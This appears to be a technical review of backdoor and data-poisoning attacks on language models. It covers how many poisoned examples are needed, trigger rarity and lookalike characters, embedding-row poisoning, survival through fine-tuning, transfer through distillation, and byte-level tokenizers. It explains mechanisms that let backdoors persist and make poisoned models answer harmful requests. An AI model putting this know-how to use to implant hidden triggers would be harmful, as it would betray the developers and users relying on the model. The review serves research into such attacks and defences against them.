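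In all of these tests, "frequency" means how often something appears in the data. Some analyses of backdoors use the term in the Fourier sense, for how rapidly a function's output changes as its input changes. A claim that networks learn a backdoor as a "low-frequency" function is therefore about the function's shape and isn't evidence about rare tokens.

### How few is few?

In this study, the attack success rate went from zero to above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger type as the number of poisoned functions rose from 3 to 9 out of 10,000. The exception was PLBART with triggers that another model had written separately for each function, so the examples shared no fixed pattern. Triggers that were identical in every poisoned example worked better than those with some variation.

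The fixed trigger is a rare sequence of fairly ordinary code tokens. The rarest, "println", appears in 1% of the functions. So the result supports the claim that a model can learn a rare sequence from very few examples, even when none of its tokens is rare.

It is less clear how far this extends to larger datasets. With 20 poisoned examples, fixed triggers had attack success rates above 60% in CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with training sets of 100,000 to 300,000 functions, but PLBART learned no backdoor in that range. The abstract of Wang and colleagues states that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 implant a backdoor, but in their results for the full dataset, the attack success rate was only 14.1% for one combination of model and trigger, and between 0% and 2.9% for the other five.

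These results depend on the number of poisoned examples as well as the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.01%, a set of 10,000 functions has one poisoned example, which had no effect. A set of 200,000 has 20 poisoned examples, and all the trigger types worked in CodeT5 and CodeT5+. The number matters because the model needs enough repetitions to learn the pattern, and adding clean functions without the trigger does little to contradict it. The extra functions do cause more updates unrelated to the trigger, which may be why the attack faded on the largest set.

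How well a model learns the trigger also depends heavily on batch size. Most of the tests used a batch size of 1, where the model updates its parameters after every example, so each poisoned function gets its own update. In a batch of 32, its effect is averaged with those of 31 clean functions. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate fell from above 80% with a batch size of 1 to below 5% with a batch size of 32.

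Some of that drop could be due to less training. A larger batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, and at a batch size of 32 PLBART summarized even clean functions very poorly (a quality score of 2.7, compared with 18.3 for a clean model in the default set-up). It had barely learned its main task, so it may not have had enough updates to learn the backdoor either.

More training can make the attack less effective. With 5 poisoned functions, the fixed trigger's success rate on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had started to memorise the five functions in full, so it no longer recognised the trigger in new code. An attacker who can only plant data doesn't control how long the developer trains the model.

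### Why clean fine-tuning may leave the trigger alone

Developers who download a poisoned model often fine-tune it on clean data. Kurita and colleagues expected rare triggers such as "cf" to survive this, since clean data that lacks the trigger hardly changes its embedding.

A short calculation shows what this does and doesn't protect. Let $L_P$ be the loss on the attacker's triggered examples, which is low while the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the clean fine-tuning data. After one simple training step with learning rate $\eta$, the attacker's loss changes by about

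$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta \sum_j \frac{\partial L_P}{\partial \theta_j}\cdot\frac{\partial L_{FT}}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the model's parameters $\theta_j$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions overall, the attacker's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The row of a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data contributes nothing to the sum. All the damage therefore comes from the parameters that every input shares, which determine how the model interprets that row. The row can stay exactly as the attacker left it while the rest of the model stops reading it as "positive".

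Kurita and colleagues used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. Before poisoning the model, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly indicate the target label, a step they call embedding surgery. The embedding of "cf" therefore started as a blend of words such as "great" and "amazing". They then trained the whole model on the poisoned data, with an added penalty whenever the gradients of the poisoning and fine-tuning losses pointed in opposite directions. The penalty favours versions of the backdoor that fine-tuning is less likely to undo.

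The resulting BERT, fine-tuned on clean SST-2 sentences, labelled every triggered negative sentence positive. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The attack still worked every time when Kurita and colleagues poisoned the model using only other review datasets, but a higher learning rate during fine-tuning weakened it considerably.

| Fine-tuning on SST-2 | Label flip rate |
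|---|---|
| Standard settings (learning rate 0.00002, batch size 32) | 100% |
| Weight decay added | 100% |
| Batch size 8 | 99.7% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 65.0% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 and batch size 8 | 63.1% |

Nearly all the drop comes from the learning rate. This fits the calculation, since larger steps move the shared parameters further. The harsher settings also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model by two points. They did not remove the backdoor, as the poisoned model's flip rate stayed above the 6.3% of an unpoisoned model with the same settings. On a dataset of offensive posts, the attack still worked 100% of the time with these settings when the attacker knew that dataset.

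Under the harsher settings on SST-2, embedding surgery alone reached 38.6% and ordinary poisoning alone reached 39.5%, while the full method did much better than either. A rare token with a well-chosen embedding row therefore helps the backdoor survive, but an unchanged row isn't enough when the rest of the model changes a lot.

### Were the company names rare?

Kurita and colleagues also tried five company names as triggers: Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. The flip rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 92%. Kurita and colleagues conclude that an attacker could link arbitrary nouns to arbitrary labels, for example to make a classifier favour a company.

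The names are well known, but they probably never or almost never appear in SST-2, so they probably don't count against the importance of rarity. Kurita and colleagues don't report how often the names occur in the data, but SST-2's sentences come from film reviews collected before Airbnb existed, and reviewers had little reason to mention business software. For a model fine-tuned on SST-2, "Splunk" is about as rare as "cf".

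BERT's tokenizer probably splits some of these names into several pieces, as it does with many names missing from its vocabulary. Those names may be rare sequences of common pieces. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a trigger has to be rare in the task's data but can be common elsewhere. A different test, such as one with "Nvidia" as the trigger in a set of graphics-card reviews, would be needed to show that the attack also works with a name that is common in the fine-tuning data.

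### A backdoor in one row

*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called Embedding Poisoning, which changes only one rare word's row of the embedding matrix in a trained BERT classifier. The attacker inserts this trigger word into many sentences and adjusts its row until the classifier gives the target label to all of them.

In BERT's base version, an embedding row has 768 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. Because no other parameter changes, the model gives the same output as before for any text that doesn't contain the trigger. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 92.55% before and after the attack.

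The attacker doesn't need text from the same task. With Wikipedia sentences in place of reviews, the attack worked 100% of the time on SST-2, 98.6% on IMDB and 99.9% on Amazon reviews. Changing only one row also preserves accuracy on clean text. When Yang and colleagues instead trained all the parameters on poisoned Wikipedia sentences, clean accuracy on SST-2 fell to 62.4%.

They also gave each of five rare words a different target label in a five-label task. Each trigger worked nearly every time, and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change.

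Embedding Poisoning rescales the trigger's embedding row after each step to keep its original length. A scan for rows of unusual length, like the input-norm measure Land and Bartolo use to find under-trained tokens, would therefore miss it.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacked models on clean data for three passes. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards. In the table, "ordinary poisoning" means training the whole model on poisoned examples.

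| Data used for the attack | Data used for clean fine-tuning | Ordinary poisoning | Embedding Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 94.2% | 100% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 34.6% | 98.3% |

An unpoisoned model scored 7% to 9% on the same measure. In three of the four cases, ordinary poisoning survived almost as well as the one-row method. The one-row method made a large difference only when the attacker had short sentences and the developer fine-tuned on long reviews. Yang and colleagues suspect that a backdoor trained on short texts weakens as the texts get longer.

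The method shows that the embedding of one token can carry an entire backdoor, which makes the mechanism in the counting example more plausible. It doesn't show that a model learns from few examples, since Yang and colleagues used up to 20,000 constructed sentences in the version that needs no task data. It also needs write access to the model's weights, unlike an attack that plants text on websites.

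Changing a single embedding row would work for an altered character only if the alteration produces a token with few other uses. Changing the row for the Cyrillic е would work in an English review classifier, where that token hardly ever appears. In a model that also reads Russian, it would affect almost every Russian sentence, and someone would notice. There is less reason to expect a backdoor to persist when its trigger is a rare sequence of common tokens, because clean fine-tuning keeps updating the rows of those tokens.

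### What happens when another model copies the backdoor?

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, on a dataset that the developer chooses. They asked whether a backdoor in the teacher would reach the student if that dataset was clean.

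De Muri and colleagues first tested six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2. Odd strings or specific phrases triggered these models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The researchers distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then built their own backdoor, whose trigger was three words from Alpaca placed at separate random positions in the request. The table shows three of the six earlier attacks and the new one.

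| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Three words from Alpaca | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |

None of the six earlier backdoors had an attack success rate above 6% in the student. Several of those teachers had weak backdoors, which could explain some of the failures. But "SUDO" worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and almost never in the student, so a strong backdoor can also fail to transfer.

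De Muri and colleagues argue that earlier backdoors don't pass from teacher to student because their triggers are rare, appearing in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. If the trigger never appears in the distillation data, the teacher's probabilities contain no sign of the backdoor for the student to copy.

Their own method, T-MTB, uses words that are common individually but seldom appear together. One of these words alone may raise the teacher's probability of the hidden behaviour only slightly, say from 0.1% to 1%. The teacher's written answers would still look normal, but the student trains on the probabilities, so it learns the small increase too. Over thousands of instructions, it learns to associate each word with the behaviour, and the three words together are enough to trigger it.

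To make this work, they had to control the teacher's training data. They removed every clean instruction that contained a trigger word, so no clean example contradicted the link between the words and the backdoor. In terms of the counting example, they made common words artificially rare. The words were absent from the clean data when the teacher learned the backdoor and frequent in the data the student learned it from.

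Further tests support this explanation. After all the instructions containing a trigger word were removed from Alpaca, the backdoor transferred more strongly as they were gradually put back. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the three words, which are by far the most numerous. Single-word triggers transferred poorly.

They also compared ways of choosing the words. For Alpaca, the candidates ranged from the most frequent words, "following", "given" and "sentence", which each occur more than 6,000 times, to "lawyers", "Columbia" and "insane", which never occur in the instructions. Across datasets, more frequent words tended to transfer better than absent ones, but no single rule was best on every dataset. The main results use whichever rule worked best for each dataset, so they show a bad case rather than a typical one.

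Attack success rates also make some of the transfers look clearer than they are. With Qwen2.5 models, the student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45.3% without it. With a Llama 2 teacher and a Mistral student, the rates were about the same, at 20.7% and 21.1%. In these cases distillation mostly made the student less safe in general. The trigger made a bigger difference in a harmless version of the backdoor, which made the model answer in French. The Qwen2.5 student answered in French 49.7% of the time with the trigger and 1.7% without it, and the Mistral student 68.6% and 3.3%.

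Fine-tuning seems to preserve rare triggers and distillation seems to remove them, in both cases because the clean training data doesn't contain the trigger. Training on that data does little to remove a backdoor the model already has, and it gives a student model that starts without the backdoor no way to learn it. De Muri and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't rely on distillation to remove backdoors, because an attacker who expects it can choose common words as triggers.

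A backdoor triggered by a Cyrillic е inside an English word would probably be lost if the distillation data is all English, since the student would never be trained on the teacher's response to that character. The outcome is harder to predict with multilingual data, where the trigger's tokens might each be common but rarely appear together, like the trigger words in T-MTB. But those words were scattered at random positions, which encouraged the teacher to respond a little to each one. A teacher that has learned to respond only when "gr", "е" and "at" are next to each other might not react to ordinary Russian text, so its student would have no backdoor behavior to copy.

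## Have altered characters been shown to work as triggers?

Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that lookalike letters work as triggers in BERT, and they got similar results with translation and question answering models. All three models had an unknown token, which most current language models lack, so it isn't clear that the results carry over.

### Toxic comments

The main test used comments from a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, labeled for six kinds of abuse. Li and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it had any label, which gave 16,225 toxic comments, and added the same number of harmless ones. They set aside a tenth for testing, which left about 29,200 for training.

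The researchers poisoned toxic comments by replacing one to five neighbouring characters in each with lookalikes and changing the label to non-toxic. They then fine-tuned BERT on the clean and poisoned comments together for three passes. An abuse filter with this backdoor would let through any comment that contains the trigger.

The next table shows the effect on a milder sentence than the ones in the dataset. The three altered letters are in bold. The example assumes that BERT's vocabulary has every normal word in the sentence but lacks the lookalikes.

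| Position | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| no trigger | You sing like a rusty gate. | you, sing, like, a, rusty, gate, . |
| front | **You** sing like a rusty gate. | [UNK], sing, like, a, rusty, gate, . |
| middle | You sing **lik**e a rusty gate. | you, sing, [UNK], a, rusty, gate, . |
| rear | You sing like a rusty g**ate**. | you, sing, like, a, rusty, [UNK], . |

With 3% of the training comments poisoned, which is 876 comments, Li and colleagues got these attack success rates:

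| Characters replaced | Front | Middle | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

The backdoor did not visibly reduce clean performance, as measured by AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 94.80% for the clean model and between 94.21% and 95.32% for the 15 poisoned ones. With a trigger of three characters at the front, 87 poisoned comments (0.3%) were enough for a success rate of 97.91%.

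Some of these attacks might have succeeded without a backdoor. If the altered word is the only insult in a comment, BERT receives the unknown token in its place, and a clean model might also call the comment harmless. Li and colleagues don't report how often a clean model misclassifies the altered comments, but it seems unlikely that hiding the first word would make it miss 98% of toxic comments.

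It's less clear why longer triggers work better, since one missing character is enough to turn a whole word into the unknown token. One possible reason is that BERT's vocabulary does contain some lookalikes, such as the Cyrillic letters. Suppose each replaced character has the same independent chance $q$ of being missing, and the attack works whenever at least one is. With $n$ replaced characters, the success rate would be

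$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The one-character result at the front gives $q = 0.837$, which predicts 97.3% for two characters and 99.6% for three. The measured rates are 94.95% and 98.65%, so this effect could be much of the explanation. A longer trigger can also extend into a second word and produce a second unknown token. Counting the unknown tokens in the poisoned comments would show how much each effect matters.

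### A particular character, or any unknown token?

Since the unknown token doesn't identify the character behind it, BERT can't have learned to react to one particular lookalike. Li and colleagues likewise explain that their attack ties the unknown token to the attacker's output. In practice the trigger is an unknown token, perhaps in a certain part of the comment.

Li and colleagues argue that a filter has to accept emoji and other unusual characters because social media posts are full of them. But their frequency also makes accidental activation more likely, since an abusive comment with an unusual emoji in the right place might get past the filter.

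The high AUC doesn't rule this out. The test set had 3,245 comments, and if only a few of the toxic ones contained natural unknown tokens, misclassifying those few would hardly change the score. Toxic comments in the training data that contained natural unknown tokens would have weakened the attack, because they kept their correct label. The attack still succeeded with 87 poisoned comments, which suggests that such comments were rare or that BERT also used the token's position.

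Testing the poisoned model on toxic comments with natural unknown tokens would show how often they trigger the backdoor by accident. Another control would separate the effect of the lookalike from that of the unknown token. BERT's vocabulary has an entry for the Cyrillic е, so a word with that letter splits into pieces, while a lookalike with no entry turns the whole word into the unknown token. Researchers could poison one model with each kind of lookalike, using the same comments, and also run the altered test comments through a clean model. If only the lookalike with no entry worked, the unknown token would be responsible. If both worked equally well, a rare sequence of ordinary pieces would be enough to act as a trigger, and the result would be far more relevant to GPT-style models.

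### Translation and question answering

The translation experiment by Li and colleagues provides some evidence on this question. They fine-tuned an English-to-French model on about 40.8 million sentence pairs. In each poisoned pair, they replaced the first three letters or digits of the English sentence with random lookalikes and began the French side with an extra sentence saying that more information on the election was available on "our website". They counted the attack as a success if the model's translation contained that sentence.

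The attack succeeded almost every time on 1,000 test sentences, even at the lowest poisoning rate of 0.05%. Translation quality on clean text was, if anything, slightly higher than without the poison. But 0.05% of the 40.8 million training sentence pairs is about 20,400 pairs, so this isn't evidence that a few examples are enough.

The backdoor was much more sensitive to position than to the choice of character. The table gives success rates for a trigger at the front, as in training, and elsewhere in the sentence. (Li and colleagues describe the trigger's size as a number of characters in one place and a number of words in another.)

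| Where the trigger stands | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the sentence | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Random position | 9.1% | 20.1% | 35.6% |
| End of the sentence | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

This model seems to have learned a rule like "unknown tokens at the start of the sentence". It had evidently not learned to react to unknown tokens wherever they occur, and it can't have relied on one fixed character, because the lookalikes were random. A rule limited to the start of the sentence would cause fewer accidental activations than a rule about unknown tokens in general.

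Whether altered characters can work as a trigger also depends on the tokenizer. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the trigger replaces the first three letters of "Unfortunately" with a bold italic U, a Gothic n and a typewriter-style f from Unicode's mathematical symbols. By default, SentencePiece applies NFKC normalization, which turns all three back into ordinary letters, so this trigger would disappear before the text reached the model.

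Li and colleagues also tested BERT on question answering, using 92,024 training questions that the model had to answer by copying text from a short passage. To poison a question, they altered a few of its characters, inserted a fixed sentence such as "An apple a day keeps the doctor away." into the passage, and labeled that sentence as the correct answer. With 27 poisoned questions, the model gave the planted answer 91.12% of the time.

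This is the smallest amount of poison in the study, but the altered letters may not be what triggered the answer. In training, the inserted sentence appeared only in poisoned examples and was always the answer, so the model could have learned to copy it whenever it appeared in a passage, regardless of the question's spelling. Accuracy on clean questions can't reveal this, because clean passages don't contain the sentence. Li and colleagues also found that backdoors trained with altered letters in one part of the question could be activated by altered letters in another part, which fits either explanation. Inserting the sentence and leaving the question unaltered could have distinguished the two, but they don't report that test.

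### Models without an unknown token

Four years later, *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) used this study as its example of a lookalike trigger and repeated the explanation that the altered text becomes an unknown token. That is correct for BERT but not for Llama 3 or the GPT models, whose tokenizers split an unusual character into bytes or give it its own token.

Researchers have also tried invisible characters. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) lists them among earlier ways of hiding a trigger, though its own trigger is the length of the input. No one seems to have planted lookalike or invisible characters inside ordinary words, trained a large model with a byte-based tokenizer on them, and reported both the resulting tokens and the attack success rate. The closest result is from the previous section, where Greek letters and emoji worked well as triggers in three code models, but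 those characters stood alone in a line of dead code.

Two recent papers are not direct evidence, although they sound like it. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made four reasoning models keep thinking until they reached the token limit. They suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger with lookalike letters, for example in a word like "Hi". Their main experiments used "!!!!!", a single token in the models' vocabularies, and they installed the backdoor by overwriting that token's embedding row with an optimised vector. On three sets of maths problems, every response with the trigger reached the 4,000-token limit, compared with at most 14% of responses from the original models.

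The text of the trigger hardly matters in this attack, because the effect comes entirely from the vector. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their vector with the closest one already in the vocabulary, the attack stopped working. So the experiment doesn't suggest that an odd character has any effect of its own, and someone who can only plant training text couldn't carry out the attack.

The other paper, *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* by Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), uses the term "invisible tokens" for four new entries that the attacker adds to the vocabulary. A separate program feeds them to the model out of the user's sight. These tokens are unrelated to invisible Unicode characters, and the attack requires control of the software that runs the model.

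### How few documents a large model needs

Most evidence on poisoning large models therefore concerns other kinds of trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

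Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

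With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked in models of every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so the poison came to

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data. The largest model thus needed no more poison than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

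In further experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the poisoning rate, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, which would also fit the effect of batch size in the code models. At least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

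These results make an attack with altered characters more plausible, because they suggest that a few hundred web pages could be enough to backdoor even a large model. But Souly and colleagues used a fixed string as the trigger. They varied the size of the model and the amounts of poison and clean data, and didn't compare strings that split into tokens differently, so the study can't show whether the trigger's tokens made it easy to learn.

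The paper mentions GPT-4o's public tokenizer, which supplied the random tokens for the gibberish, but looking up the trigger there may not show how the models split it. The documents contain 400 to 900 random tokens and a short piece of English, so they should average roughly 800 tokens by that tokenizer's count. The reported average is twice that, so the models probably used a different tokenizer.

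A trigger doesn't have to look strange to work when little of the training data is poisoned. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) used the names of people and fictional characters as triggers in two text-classification tasks and poisoned less than 1% of the training data. In one task, labelling the film-review sentences of SST-2, poisoned examples that simply contained the name gave an attack success rate of at least 94.3% in all ten models, which included BERT, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. Most of these models have no unknown token. The names may well be rare in the training data, like the company names in Kurita and colleagues' experiment, but a name such as "James Bond" is not a strange sequence of characters. Altering a letter may therefore disguise the trigger better without making the backdoor any easier to learn.

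### Does it help if the trigger has more tokens?

An altered word usually splits into more tokens than the original, but the results for toxic comments don't show a link between token count and attack success. Five altered characters in one word still produce a single unknown token, so success rose from 83.70% to 99.45% mostly because that token appeared more reliably.

The names that Xue and colleagues used as triggers don't settle the question either. "Godzilla" worked 96.1% of the time, "Shaun the Sheep" 92.9% and "Pepe the King Prawn" over 99%. These rates show no obvious trend, but they don't rule one out, because each comes from a different model and the second also comes from a different task.

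Zhang and colleagues varied trigger length in one model while keeping the task the same, optimising prefixes of 1, 2, 5 and 10 embedding vectors. Longer prefixes sped up learning of the attack and often led to a lower final loss, but one vector was enough for complete success. Because they optimised the vectors directly, a longer prefix gave them more numbers to adjust, an advantage that a trigger planted in text doesn't have. The extra-word experiment on CodeT5+ in the previous section is still the best evidence that longer triggers help when there are few poisoned examples.

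In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) treat a trigger as any piece of text, from a letter to a sentence. They tie it to a fixed output vector, such as one of all ones, instead of a label, so that the backdoor can carry over to tasks the attacker doesn't know about. One of their examples is "Don Quixote", two words that they count as four tokens. The attacker has full control of the weights in this method, so even a good result for long triggers would be weak evidence of how easily a model learns one from a few planted pages.

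### How exact does the trigger have to be?

A backdoor that reacts only to the exact trigger string is harder to find than one that also reacts to similar strings. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested lookalike letters, found that backdoors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B reacted to much more than the exact trigger. The triggers made the models answer harmful requests. The researchers cut each trigger into shorter pieces and tried every piece on 50 requests. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

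| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (the planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMagi | 40% | 42% |
| adMagic | 48% | 16% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (the planted trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

They conclude that the exact form of the trigger makes little difference. The figures support a weaker claim, since most pieces did worse than the full trigger and "gic" hardly worked in Qwen2.5. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, so small gaps in the table are not meaningful. The comparison also lacks the rate for the same requests with no trigger. If training had made the models more willing to answer harmful requests in general, "Cur" would appear to work even if it did not activate the backdoor.

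The same paper describes an automatic search for triggers, which found garbled strings that worked about as well as the planted ones. In Llama 2, the average success rates were 80.34% for the strings it found and 82.36% for the planted triggers. But the search uses a technique from GCG, a method for finding strings that make even models without a backdoor answer harmful requests, so some of the strings might work on a clean model too.

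Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. When they tested their language-switching backdoor with strings that looked similar to the trigger, the model rarely switched to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request, and similar-looking strings rarely worked there either.

The training data could explain the difference. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues included as many examples of refusing harmful requests without the trigger as of answering them with it, so the model had to learn to answer only when the trigger was present. Li, Han and colleagues put the trigger into every harmful request they used to implant their backdoors, which gives a model less reason to distinguish the trigger from the request.

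For an altered word, clean text already provides part of this contrast. If "grеat" with a Cyrillic е is the trigger, the training data will contain many ordinary uses of "great" with other labels, and a model that reacted to both spellings would make many mistakes. The data will contain hardly any examples of "great" with a different foreign letter, so training does little to teach the model to ignore those. The backdoor might therefore stay inactive on the normal spelling but respond to other lookalikes. The poisoned models in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, could be used to test part of this. Their developers planted harmless triggers of three Latin words and released the models for research, so others could swap single letters in those phrases for lookalikes and count how often the backdoor still responds.

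## Are byte-level and tokenizer-free models less exposed?

Models that read raw bytes or characters usually cope better with altered letters than models with a subword tokenizer, but that doesn't make them harder to backdoor. In a 2026 experiment on DNA, a model that reads single letters learned all three planted triggers, while a model that reads blocks of six letters failed to learn one of them.

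### How these models read text

The simplest design is ByT5, which Google released in 2021. Its vocabulary has 259 entries, one for each of the 256 byte values and three special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker. It doesn't merge bytes or normalise text, and it doesn't need an unknown token because every character can be encoded in UTF-8. CANINE, another Google model from the same year, takes code points as input instead of bytes.

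Byte-level models have to process longer sequences. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, counted 4.40 units per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word with ByT5's vocabulary. The 13 other tokenizers needed between 1.14 and 1.75 units per English word. A model that does a full step of computation for every byte therefore does several times as much work on the same text, and later designs mostly differ in how they avoid this extra computation.

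*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) groups bytes into patches and runs the large part of the model once per patch. A small byte-level model first estimates how hard each byte is to predict from the bytes before it. Like GlitchMiner, it uses entropy as the measure, but over the 256 possible values of the next byte.

In the basic version, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", this happens at the G and the e, so the G becomes its own patch and the rest of the name, which is easy to guess after "Ge", forms one long patch. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, the large model processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. An 8-billion-parameter version averaged 61.1 on seven standard tasks, compared with 60.0 for a model with Llama 3's tokenizer trained on the same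 amount of text.

Other recent designs shorten the text in different ways. MrT5 (2025) deletes redundant positions inside the model, and H-Net (2025) learns where to put the boundaries along with the rest of the model. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) describes DeepMem, which halves the sequence seven times, from 2,048 bytes to 16 positions. Its second stream keeps the eight bits of every byte exactly, so the shortening loses no spelling.

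In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a tokenizer only during training. About 90% of the training documents are tokens and 10% are bytes, with markers that identify the format. After training, the model runs on bytes alone. At 14 billion parameters, it did slightly better on two sets of coding problems than a model that always used tokens.

### What one lookalike letter changes

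The table shows how a byte-level model without patches reads the word "lower" and four altered versions of it.

| Text | Bytes (base 16) | Original bytes kept |
|---|---|---|
| lower | 6C 6F 77 65 72 | 5 of 5 |
| lpwer (typo) | 6C **70** 77 65 72 | 4 of 5 |
| lоwer (Cyrillic о) | 6C **D0 BE** 77 65 72 | 4 of 5 |
| lｏwer (full-width ｏ) | 6C **EF BD 8F** 77 65 72 | 4 of 5 |
| lower with a zero-width space after the l | 6C **E2 80 8B** 6F 77 65 72 | 5 of 5 |

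Replacing the "o" in "lower" with its Cyrillic lookalike changes one byte into two and leaves the other four unchanged. A byte-level model therefore looks up the same embeddings as before for l, w, e and r. If a subword tokenizer encodes "lower" as one token, the altered word shares no tokens with the original.

Patches complicate this a little, because a lookalike may well change how the Byte Latent Transformer groups the bytes that follow. Once the byte D0 has appeared in the middle of an English word, the small model can't predict the next byte well, so the entropy should rise and the rest of the word will probably fall into more patches than usual. The lookalike can't change how the text before it is grouped, because patch boundaries depend only on earlier bytes. BPE doesn't guarantee this, and in the earlier example a change to the last letter of "quantize" also broke up the letters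 before it. The large model still builds each patch from the bytes themselves.

### Robustness to noisy text

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer better than most studies. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, documents and starting values but different tokenizers. One model used ByT5's byte vocabulary (in a Llama-style model, not ByT5 itself). They then asked simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in normal and altered spelling. They report the relative drop in accuracy:

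$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on normal text} - \text{accuracy on altered text}}{\text{accuracy on normal text}}$$

A drop of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of its correct answers, and a negative value means it did better on the altered text.

| Tokenizer | Lookalike letters, English | Zero-width characters, Farsi | Zero-width characters, Chinese | Styled Unicode letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
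| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 |

The byte model lost about half as much accuracy as the average model on lookalike letters, but three subword tokenizers lost even less. It did worse than average with zero-width characters in Farsi, which normally uses them to control how letters join. The English test set has 1,180 examples, about 28 for each of 42 kinds of alteration. A drop of 0.06 is therefore one or two questions, so the ranking of the better tokenizers on lookalikes means little.

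The last column shows that XGLM is robust to styled letters. Its tokenizer applies NFKC, which converts them to ordinary letters before they reach the model. The byte model receives each styled letter as three or four unfamiliar bytes and does no better than the average model.

Across all types of alteration, the byte model's average drop was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.24 for the 14 models. TokenMonster, whose 32,000 entries were learned from English text alone, was the most robust, at 0.17. Each model trained on 100 billion units, which came to 100 GB of text for the byte model and between 216 and 477 GB for the others. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness stayed much the same.

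The advantage of bytes is clearer in program code. Zheng and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on coding problems and on five altered variants of each, with renamed functions, different formatting, rewritten syntax or reworded descriptions. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved all five variants.

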